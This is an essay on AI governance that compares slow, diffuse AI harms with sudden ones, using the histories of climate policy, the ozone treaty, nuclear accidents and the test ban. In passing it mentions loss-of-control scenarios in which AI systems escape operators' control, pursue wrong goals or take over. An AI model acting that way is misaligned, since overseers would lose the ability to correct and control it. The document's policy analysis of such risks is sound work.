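# Which AI Risks Resemble Climate Change and Which Resemble Sudden Catastrophe

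## Gradual and sudden harm, and why the difference matters to governments

Governments act on some dangers within months of a first alarm and negotiate over others for decades. Climate change is the standard example of slow action. The first World Climate Conference met in 1979, but states did not adopt the Kyoto Protocol until 1997 or the Paris Agreement until 2015. By contrast, after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, governments had agreed on two conventions by September, one on notifying other states of a nuclear accident and one on helping them after it. Artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm gradually or suddenly. People who want governments to prevent that harm need some idea of which kinds governments are likely to negotiate over for decades and which could lead to an agreement within months.

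Gradual and sudden harms differ mainly in three properties. *Spread* is how thinly the harm falls across people, from a few identifiable victims to a whole population in which nobody can name a person harmed. *Delay* is the time between the conduct that causes a harm and the moment people can see it. *Traceability* is how far investigators can show that the harm happened, that AI caused it, and whose conduct was responsible. Exhaust from a lorry in 1975 added a trace of warming for everybody, but the warming took decades to show, and no court could match a particular drought to that lorry. When a reactor explodes, investigators can identify when and where it happened and who operated the reactor. The three properties often go together, but not always. A worker who breathes in asbestos may fall ill thirty years later, yet doctors can name the disease and often the employer.

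Most AI harms that researchers and officials discuss fall into five families. Job displacement is the loss of paid work, or of the chance to get it, as AI takes over tasks people used to do. Epistemic erosion is the gradual loss of a society's ability to tell what is true, agree on facts and trust evidence. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance in a cyberattack. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside its operators' control in a way they did not intend.

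Lost jobs, eroded knowledge and waning influence look at first like climate change, while misuse and loss of control look like Chernobyl. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a similar distinction between accumulative and decisive AI risk. But this division is only a starting point, because misuse can also harm many people slightly. If fraudsters use AI to take small sums from millions of people, their victims may be as scattered as those of air pollution.

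### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the most widely used explanation of why the shape of a harm affects what governments do about it. Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy in the United States for the 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon's explanation borrowed from an older "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers arise separately and meet partly by chance. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces extracts in which Kingdon observes that people often devise solutions to keep a job or expand a unit, without a particular problem in mind.

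Kingdon sorted this disorder into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials regard as problems. Officials learn of these conditions from indicators such as the unemployment rate, from complaints about existing programmes, and from events. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) gives much the same account four decades later. The proposal stream, which Kingdon calls the policy stream, contains the ideas that circulate among specialists such as researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts. These specialists try out their ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and revise them after each rejection. Kingdon calls this "softening up" and says that it often takes years. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want, and the national mood as elected officials read it.

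A dangerous road junction in a small town shows how the streams fit together. Collisions increase each year, and parents write to the council. A traffic engineer designed a roundabout six years ago and has shown the plan to several committees. The ruling party has promised to spend nothing on roads, so the plan is shelved until that party loses an election. For a short time afterwards, the problem, the proposal and the political support are all present at once.

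That short while is a *policy window*, a period when attention, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, making a large policy change possible. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that these windows are often brief, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that most close before anyone uses them. Attention tends to shift abruptly to another problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch, which is why the engineer's old drawing mattered. An AI policy proposal drafted after an incident will therefore often come too late.

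Slow harms are at a disadvantage in this scheme because they reach officials mainly through indicators, which Kingdon thought seldom win attention without "a little push". He thought a disaster could provide that push, but so could a policymaker's personal experience or a symbol that catches on. The book's example of a symbol is the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. No disaster was involved; the scanner gave people a picture of a problem they already vaguely sensed. A slow AI harm could in principle reach the agenda in the same way.

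### Birkland's focusing events

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, made the disaster part of Kingdon's idea precise enough to measure. His *After Disaster* compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting definition the gold standard among students of disaster policy. It covers events that are sudden and relatively rare, and that do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

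Suppose a gas main explodes under a residential street. The explosion meets every part of the definition, and neighbours are filming it before the mayor has been briefed. Lead that has leached from the same town's water pipes for thirty years also harms a definable community, and may have hurt more people, but it was never sudden, and the water company may have known about it long before the residents did. The last part of the definition, simultaneous discovery, has its own political effect. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper that revises the earlier theory, notes that such an event reaches the agenda even when some people would rather keep the dispute small. Insiders who learn of a problem first have time to keep it small.

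Here, a *focusing event* means a sudden, visible harm or near miss that policymakers and the public learn about at the same time and that pushes an issue up the agenda. Writers on AI often call this a warning shot.

Birkland always wrote of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell how much attention an event will get until afterwards; the original studies looked for effects over the following two years. Many disasters change little. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan suggesting that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open instead as experience of the same problem accumulates. They also note that school shootings draw intense attention but rarely lead to new policy, because opposing camps flood the debate with rival accounts of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution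 Act of 1990. Birkland attributes this partly to the setting. Television showed oiled animals in the Alaskan wilderness, and the same spill on an industrial coast would probably have shocked fewer people. The deadlock matters as much as the pictures, because Congress had been arguing over the subject well before the tanker ran aground. On Birkland's account, events can break deadlocks and speed up existing trends, but they do not create new policies by themselves.

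While the window is open, advocates of change try to attach a waiting proposal to the event before the alarm fades. Their opponents try to slow things down until the public starts to notice what the proposal would cost. Both sides also fight over what the event means. Birkland's 2019 paper treats a large event as a symbol that each camp interprets to suit itself, a retreat from the earlier theory, which implied that an event teaches people about the "real" problem behind it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, different countries came to different conclusions about nuclear power.

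A treaty could be hard to reach even after an AI disaster. Kingdon and Birkland based their accounts of policy change on the United States, where one legislature has to act. A legally binding international agreement needs several governments to interpret the same event in compatible ways while policy change is still possible in each country.

DeLeo and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Deborah Stone, observe that officials can use the suddenness of an event to present it as unforeseeable, and so shift responsibility from human failure to chance. An AI company could do the same after an accident. Because even a sudden harm can be hard to blame on anyone, traceability needs a grade separate from speed.

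The COVID-19 pandemic is hard to classify as either sudden or gradual. Commentators in 2020 routinely called it a focusing event, but DeLeo and colleagues disagreed because experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months, and it was not confined to a particular place. To measure its effect, they counted mentions of COVID-19, SARS, avian and swine influenza and Ebola in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020, and modelled how those counts changed with the number of cases. They found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on the media and congressional agendas. They judged that it had not led to robust lessons that governments could apply to similar hazards, but they published in March 2021, which was early to draw that conclusion.

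Their more useful finding for AI is that the distinction between gradual and sudden harm becomes less clear when indicators accumulate quickly. The swine influenza of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 sickened and killed thousands of people within months, and officials responded much as they would to a sudden shock. By the same reasoning, governments would respond differently to job losses spread over twenty years than to the same number within one year.

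### Earlier comparisons with climate change and nuclear winter

Several writers have compared AI to climate change, usually to give advice. The fullest attempt is *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay on the blog Second Thoughts. It argues that misinformation, job loss and machine takeover would all result from growing AI capabilities, just as heatwaves, droughts and rising seas all result from the level of greenhouse gases. It adds that many parties contribute to both, and that neither has an obvious safe level, so a limit of 2°C or of a trillion model parameters is bound to be somewhat arbitrary. The essay therefore recommends a patient strategy of building organisations, cultivating officials, winning small early victories, and treating all AI risks as one cause, much as campaigners against sea-level rise and campaigners against drought share an enemy.

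The essay's best evidence is the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate and energy law of 2022. Organisations that had spent years on climate policy supplied many of its well-designed details, an example of what Kingdon calls "softening up".

The essay acknowledges several differences between AI risk and climate change. No instrument measures AI risk the way thermometers measure warming, and AI moves faster. Safety measures for AI should cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system, and many AI developers admit the danger, whereas few oil companies did for most of the climate movement's history. Most importantly, the essay claims that AI has no sharp threshold except the point at which a system could escape human control. This exception covers the harm that worries many AI researchers most, and a strategy of patience suits it badly. Treating all AI risks as a single cause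 may help keep a campaign united, but it hides the differences that determine whether a government will have time to act.

Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* draws a more recent parallel and focuses on politics. Both debates centre on a point of no return, which is runaway self-improvement for AI and tipping points for the climate. Dahlgren suspects that in both cases governments lack the will to act more than they lack solutions. The post quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as saying that about 40 measures, none of them apparently very hard, would probably remove much of the danger of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal stream would then be fairly full, and the obstacle would be the politics stream. The national mood has shifted, and Dahlgren reports that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited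 about AI in daily life in September 2025, up from 37% in 2021. But general unease does not point to a specific measure for a legislature to pass, and technical fixes for misaligned systems would do little for someone who cannot find a first job.

*Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford, responds to the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack argue that the comparison with nuclear war revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. They propose comparing AI instead to nuclear winter, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, with failed harvests in countries that no missile had hit. In their view, AI disrupts global systems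 in cascades that are hard to predict, and the disruption has already begun, with disinformation that breeds distrust and synthetic media that erode a shared sense of reality.

The nuclear winter analogy captures the spread and delay of harm well, but it is weaker on traceability. A nuclear winter would begin with launches on a known day by known governments, whereas the loss of trust that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe has no comparable starting event. Climate change is a closer match for their examples. Nuclear winter better fits a harm that starts with one identifiable act and then spreads unseen, such as the release of an engineered virus.

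### Severity and the likelihood of government action

Much of this writing conflates how severe a harm would be with how likely governments are to act on it. The 2023 extinction statement ranks AI with nuclear war because of how severe the harm could be, and leaves open whether the danger would become visible in a way that prompts legislators to act. Disaster research suggests that the severity of a harm can easily be out of proportion to the government response. An oil spill remembered for its effect on wildlife ended a deadlock in Congress within a year and a half. By early 2021, a pandemic had killed more than two million people, but on DeLeo and colleagues' reading, governments had not yet learned much from it about the next one.

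The same paper lists an event's severity or wide reach among the conditions that can bring about policy change, so wide spread is less of an obstacle to regulation when the harm arrives all at once. But the grades for spread, delay and traceability indicate only how likely governments are to act, and a harm they are unlikely to regulate may still be the worst of the five. Someone who cares mainly about severity might reasonably put more effort into that harm because a disaster is unlikely to persuade governments to act.

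When governments do act, they do not always act well. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it, because many such laws do little more than send extra money to existing institutions and programmes.

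## How slow and diffuse harm affected climate policy

In 1992 governments agreed by treaty to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and in 2009 they named 2°C of warming as the limit. The emission cuts they offered that year were far too small to meet it. They almost certainly knew of the danger, since they had written it into the treaty. Three features of the harm may explain why they offered so little. Most people have not yet felt it, for a long time nobody could say whose emissions had caused which damage, and nobody knows exactly how much warming is too much. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

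### Statistics and experience

The psychologist Elke Weber gave the best-known explanation based on delay in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argued that people come to feel at risk either by suffering a harm themselves, usually more than once, or by reading a statistical description of it. Experience produces fear quickly and without effort, while statistics take slower reasoning that people have to learn. When fear and reasoning conflict, people usually go by how afraid they feel. Someone can therefore accept every figure in a climate report without feeling alarmed, and Weber argued that people take precautions mostly because they are alarmed.

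Weber and two colleagues asked people to choose between two decks of cards. Every card in the first deck paid $9. In the second, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Among people who saw a chart of what each deck contained, 72% chose the safe deck. Among people who learned by turning over cards for as long as they liked, only 24% did. Weber argues that people give most weight to recent events, so they usually give a rare loss too little weight because it hasn't happened recently, and overreact when it has.

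This experiment supports only half of the argument. It suggests that a run of uneventful experience makes people calm about a rare loss, which fits a public that has seen little serious climate damage. But the people who had only the statistics were more cautious, so statistics can evidently cause concern when people have no other information. Weber gives a similar example from vaccination, where parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine sometimes refuse it, while doctors who have seen thousands of children vaccinated safely recommend it. Climate statistics may cause less concern because people also have decades of experience with ordinary weather, and they trust that experience more.

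*Seeing Is Believing* (Weber, 2020) describes a former doctoral student's study in which people rated how much they dreaded many hazards. Climate change scored far below average, while extreme weather and natural disasters scored high. If the main obstacle to climate policy is that the harm is delayed, floods and heatwaves should give people the direct experience that statistics do not.

### What extreme weather changes

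Extreme weather generally changes people's views on climate change only slightly. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combined 302 results from 70 articles and found a correlation of 0.098 between experience of climate-related events and views on climate change. This would mean that experience accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's views. The correlation may be an overestimate, because simpler statistical models gave values of 0.05 to 0.06 and the pattern of results suggested that journals had published too few null findings.

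The effect of extreme weather on concern about climate change may also fade. In the United States, Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016) found that extreme weather was associated with greater concern only when it was recent. Ghasemi, Malavasi and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Years of Extreme Weather Events and Their Influence on Climate Beliefs*, found more lasting effects in Australia, where belief in climate change was stronger and more people voted Green in postcodes with greater long-term exposure to disasters. Repeated disasters in one place may have a lasting effect even if a single flood does not.

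Support for climate policy seems to depend more on what people think caused extreme weather than on their exposure to it. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of how much of each country's population had been exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather event. For five of the seven, exposure did not predict support for climate policies. Exposure to wildfires went with more support and exposure to heavy rain with less, but both relationships disappeared when the researchers controlled for land area and belief in climate change. People who thought that climate change had worsened their country's weather were consistently more supportive. The survey cannot show whether this belief leads to support, because people who already favour climate policy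 may be more likely to blame climate change for extreme weather.

Governments respond even less than voters. The political scientist Rowan examined national, international and subnational climate policies from 1990 to 2018, and found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters led to reforms that cut emissions. Wappenhans and colleagues looked for a quicker and easier response, a change in what politicians say, in more than 260,000 press releases from 68 parties in nine European countries between 2010 and 2020. According to CarbonCopy's *Study finds that extreme weather events do not draw political attention* (2024), fatal weather events led only Green parties to say more about the environment, and only briefly. The London School of Economics reported that politicians do talk about extreme weather, but not in terms of climate change.

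*The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) even found that disasters had a negative effect on climate legislation. Several severe storms hit western Europe within 35 days in 1990, and the paper compared the four countries with the most unusual number of disasters that year (Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) with twelve neighbours. Over the next ten years, the four passed about 0.3 fewer laws each on cutting emissions, when the average for all the countries was also about 0.3. These numbers are so small that a few laws could have reversed the result. The paper's explanation, which is plausible but which it could not test, is that after a flood, a government with little money to spare builds defences, which protect its own voters at once, and puts off emission cuts, which mostly benefit other people later.

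A flood is sudden, visible and often fatal, so it meets most of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. But it draws attention to flooding, and it can push climate policy up the agenda only if people connect it with emissions. For most of the history of climate negotiations, scientists could not make that connection for a particular flood.

### Tracing damage to emitters

Scientists can now often link a particular extreme weather event to human emissions. They run climate models with and without those emissions and compare how likely the event is in each case. If its probability is *p₀* without emissions and *p₁* with them, the share of the risk due to emissions is 1 − *p₀*/*p₁*. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) used this approach on the European heatwave of 2003 and concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer, which corresponds to a share of at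 least one half.

In 2025 researchers traced extreme heat and its economic damage to individual companies. Callahan and Mankin, writing in *Nature* in April, estimated how much each large fossil fuel producer had added to global temperature, how much that had intensified local heat, and how much the heat had cost local economies. They put the losses from Chevron's emissions between 1991 and 2020 at $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. In September, Quilcaille and colleagues examined 213 heatwaves and attributed about half of their increase in intensity since the nineteenth century to 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Both studies attribute emissions from the fuel that customers burned to the company that extracted it, but courts and legislatures have to decide whether the company or the customer should be held responsible.

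Courts have cautiously begun to consider who is liable for climate harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015 for a share of the cost of protecting the city of Huaraz from a swollen glacial lake. In May 2025 a court in Hamm dismissed his claim because a flood was very unlikely to reach his house within thirty years, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for harm on another continent. Two months later the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that breaches these duties may owe reparations, but the injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the harm. The opinion is not binding, but it makes attribution science more useful to a country that wants to sue.

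Treaties have changed much less. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated in the accompanying decision that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. In 2022 they agreed to create a fund for loss and damage, but it depends on voluntary contributions. Better traceability has so far given claimants stronger arguments without obliging any government to cut emissions faster. It also came after three decades of negotiation had settled what each country promises.

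### Paying to prevent a shared loss

Another part of the problem is that many parties must pay now to prevent a loss that would fall on all of them. Two laboratory experiments isolate this part. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008), students in groups of six received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had collected €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

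A student who gave €2 in every round of a successful group went home with €20. If nobody in a group paid, each student went home with an average of €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Of the ten groups at each level of risk, five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%. Not paying was sensible at 10%, since reaching the target cost more than it saved on average. But at 90%, half of the groups failed to protect money they could easily have saved, even though the students knew exactly how much they had to collect.

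Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, suspected that the larger obstacle was not knowing where the danger begins. They had 400 students in Magdeburg play one of four versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups per version, and told them nothing about the climate. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15 from a separate €20 that nobody could spend on chips. Before contributing, each student proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

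In one version, everyone knew the group needed 150 chips. In another, a spinning wheel picked the number after the students had contributed, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely.

| Chips needed | What the students contribute | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | All ten give 15 | €32.50 each |
| 150 | Nine give 15 and one gives nothing | €22.75 for the one |
| 100 to 200 | All ten give 20 | €30.00 each |
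| 100 to 200 | Nine give 20 and one gives 10 | €38.00 for the one, on average |
| 100 to 200 | All ten give 10 | €20.00 each |

When the group needs 150 chips, a student who gives 15 spends €6 and keeps €5. The group's chips earn that student €7.50, and the untouched €20 brings the total to €32.50. A student who gives nothing while the others pay keeps the full €11 and earns €6.75 from the others' 135 chips. But the group then falls short, so the student loses €15 of the €20 and ends with €22.75. Because cheating costs almost €10, each student can trust the others to pay out of self-interest, which makes this what economists call a coordination game.

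When the number is unknown, no single student's chips decide the outcome. Each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student, and also earns each of them the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the ten students together. Each student does better by leaving the expensive chips to others, but if they all do so, each ends up with €20 instead of €30. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all are worse off if none cooperate.

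The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. With a known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, a single student had broken a pledge. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold was uncertain, every group failed, whether or not the loss was uncertain too. With only the threshold uncertain, groups proposed 166 chips on average, pledged about 158 and contributed 77. Climate negotiators have likewise set a collective goal, pledged less than it requires and worried about whether countries would deliver even that.

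Better science would have to locate a climate threshold very precisely to help countries cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a follow-up by the same two economists in which every group failed when the threshold lay between 140 and 160 chips, but four groups in ten succeeded when it lay between 145 and 155. In their own experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues returned to groups of six with $40 each and ten rounds of payments. Nine groups in ten collected $120 when they knew this was the threshold, but only three in ten did when it could be anything up to $240. Average contributions fell only from $119 to $101, so uncertainty did less damage when students could watch each other pay over several rounds. Earlier experiments also suggest that people contribute more when there is an uncertain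 threshold than when there is none.

An uncertain threshold is a separate problem from spread, delay and traceability. It could matter just as much for AI, because nobody knows how much human influence a society can lose before the loss becomes permanent. The experiments also left out much of real climate politics, since the students had equal wealth, faced equal losses, and didn't have to win an election or answer to people in a coal-mining region.

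Two rival explanations for slow climate policy depend less on when the harm arrives or who can trace it. The first is free-riding, in which a country pays the full cost of its own cuts but receives only a small part of the benefit. This would be true even if the damage were immediate. The second is domestic conflict over who pays. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that governments have often adopted or dropped climate policies with little regard to what other countries were doing, and that the main conflict is between winners and losers within each country. Oil companies and miners know what a carbon limit would cost them, while the people it would protect are scattered and many are not yet born. Diffuse harm therefore matters in this explanation too, because it leaves the people who would benefit poorly organised. Both explanations are probably true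 to some degree, and the weather studies cannot separate them from the effects of delay.

### The ozone layer

Ozone depletion was also slow and diffuse, yet governments agreed to limit its causes while the damage was still mostly in the future. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, take years to drift up to the ozone layer and can last for decades or longer. As they destroy ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people develop skin cancer, but no one can trace a particular case to a particular spray can. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974. Manufacturers resisted regulation for most of the following decade, although the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by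 the end of the century.

The usual explanation is the ozone hole. In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. The loss had built up over years, but the public learned of it all at once, and satellite maps soon made it easy for anyone to understand. This gave a slow harm some of the political advantages of a sudden one. The hole's direct effect on the treaty is less certain. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it when delegates met in Montreal, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its part in the talks. They had proof within months, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs, so the hole may have done more to strengthen the protocol than to create it.

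Substitutes weakened the opposition to limiting CFCs. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It came to support an international limit, which would also bind its foreign competitors. CFCs were also easier to regulate because a small number of chemical companies made nearly all of them. Governments knew whose production they had to limit, even though nobody could trace a case of skin cancer to its source. Fossil fuels have far more producers, and almost every business and household depends on them.

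Governments were already cooperating on ozone when the hole was reported in May 1985. The United Nations Environment Programme had coordinated work on ozone since 1977, and governments had signed a framework convention in Vienna that March. The convention required no cuts, but it committed governments to cooperate and gave them a legal structure to which they could add a protocol. Mostafa Tolba, the programme's director, brokered many of the later compromises. The negotiators also dealt with free-riding by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the protocol. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains from free-riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to join. The restrictions thus created the kind of coordination game that a known threshold had created in the laboratory, without anyone having to know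 how much ozone the world could safely lose.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances they used in 1990. Fallout from nuclear tests, another widely spread harm, led to a treaty in 1963. Countries can therefore reach a binding agreement even when a harm is slow and diffuse. Climate negotiators faced the same kind of harm, but they had no cheap substitute for fossil fuels and no short list of companies to regulate.

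## When disasters led to treaties and when they did not

Writers who expect an AI disaster to lead to a treaty usually have nuclear history in mind. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl and banned most kinds of nuclear test less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But the destruction of Hiroshima did not lead to international control of the bomb, and governments have banned weapons that had never hurt anyone.

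| Event | Immediate harm | What governments agreed | Time elapsed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in the First World War | About 90,000 dead | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 6½ years after the war | Yes |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 110,000 to 210,000 dead by the end of the year | Nothing (the Baruch Plan failed) | – | – |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Very few deaths, but a near miss | Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 8 and 9 months | Yes |
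| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Safety reviews and guidelines, 1982–85 | 3 to 6 years | No |
| Iraqi chemical attacks, 1983–88 | Up to 5,000 dead in the town of Halabja alone | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 5 years after Halabja | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 dead within three months | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | Yes |
| SARS, 2003 | About 800 dead | Revised International Health Regulations, 2005 | 2 years | Yes |
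| Fukushima, 2011 | About 150,000 people evacuated | Action plan on nuclear safety | 6 months | No |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Millions dead | Amended health regulations, 2024 | 4 years | Yes |
| | | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 5 years | Not yet in force |
| No disaster | – | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | – | Yes |
| No disaster | – | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | – | Yes |
| No disaster | – | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | – | Yes |
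| No disaster | – | Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | – | Yes |

Governments generally reached binding agreements faster when they had to give up less. The hotline agreement required a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, whereas the 1993 convention requires governments to destroy their chemical weapons and admit inspectors.

### Nuclear accidents

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish power station detected unusual radiation two days later. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have experts draft two agreements. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus. Governments adopted them on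 26 September. One of them, the convention on notification, needed the consent of only three states and took effect a month later.

The experts had several earlier IAEA texts to work from. *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's article for the agency's bulletin, lists model agreements on mutual assistance that the IAEA had circulated in 1967, and guidelines on assistance and notification that it had published in 1984 and 1985. The guidelines grew partly out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Around 140,000 people fled, although very little radiation escaped. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but none called for a treaty.

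*When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?*, a 2025 post on the blog The Option Space, attributes the lack of a treaty after Three Mile Island to the harm staying inside the United States. American regulators could correct their own failures, whereas Chernobyl revealed that no country had a duty to warn its neighbours. The post also notes that American plant operators responded to Three Mile Island by founding an institute to inspect one another's plants, a model that operators around the world copied after Chernobyl. Much of what governments and companies used after Chernobyl therefore came from the response to Three Mile Island.

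The two 1986 conventions covered only warning and aid. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. The 2026 proposal for the United States and China to notify each other about AI resembles the quick agreements of 1986 more than the 1994 convention.

Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments adopted only a voluntary action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 convention that would have set stricter goals for old reactors as well as new ones, but in 2015 the other parties settled for a declaration. The accident had more effect within individual countries. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed technology policy, notes that Japan shut down all its reactors and later reopened some, while Germany decided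 to close its own permanently.

### Fallout and the test ban

Fallout from nuclear tests had much in common with greenhouse gases. Each atmospheric test spread radioactive particles over many countries, any cancers would appear years later, and no doctor could tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway. Kennedy (1960), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Wisconsin Association of Student Councils*, conceded that the individual tragedies were perhaps "too small to measure with statistics", though he thought they mattered morally. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, cite a tentative estimate that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Researchers produced that estimate in 2001, almost four decades after the treaty.

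The source of the fallout was much easier to identify than its victims. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons before France did in 1960, and they exploded 231 in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on people on nearby islands and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The fishermen came home with radiation sickness, and one died that September. Newspapers could now name people harmed by fallout, and within weeks of the test India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing.

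Parents thousands of miles from the Bravo test got evidence of their own children's exposure from strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body treats like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed through cows into milk, and collected in children's bones and teeth. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested measuring it in baby teeth, and a citizens' group in St Louis began to collect them. The Missouri Encyclopedia describes the "Tooth Roundups" that volunteers organised in schools. The volunteers had gathered more than 300,000 teeth by 1969. In 1963 the group announced that the amount of strontium-90 children absorbed had risen thirty-fold since 1951. The measurements proved that fallout had entered children's bodies, but could not show that it had made any particular child ill.

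The tooth survey plausibly helped with the treaty's ratification, since the physician Eric Reiss presented its results to the Senate, but some accounts give it too much credit. The encyclopedia suggests that it probably helped persuade President Eisenhower to suspend testing, but the suspension began in 1958 and the laboratory did not open until 1961. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports fifty times as much strontium-90 in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. Researchers must have calculated this well after the treaty, because children born in 1963 had not yet lost any teeth when it was signed. Higuchi's *Political Fallout* gives a broader explanation, in which fallout became unacceptable through a worldwide struggle over how uncertain the harm was and how much of it people should tolerate.

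Diplomats had been trying to end testing for several years by then. In 1958 the three testing powers agreed to a moratorium and began negotiating in Geneva, where they disagreed mainly over inspection. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 visits a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider as few as five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than about three, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The moratorium collapsed in September 1961, and the superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in that year and the next.

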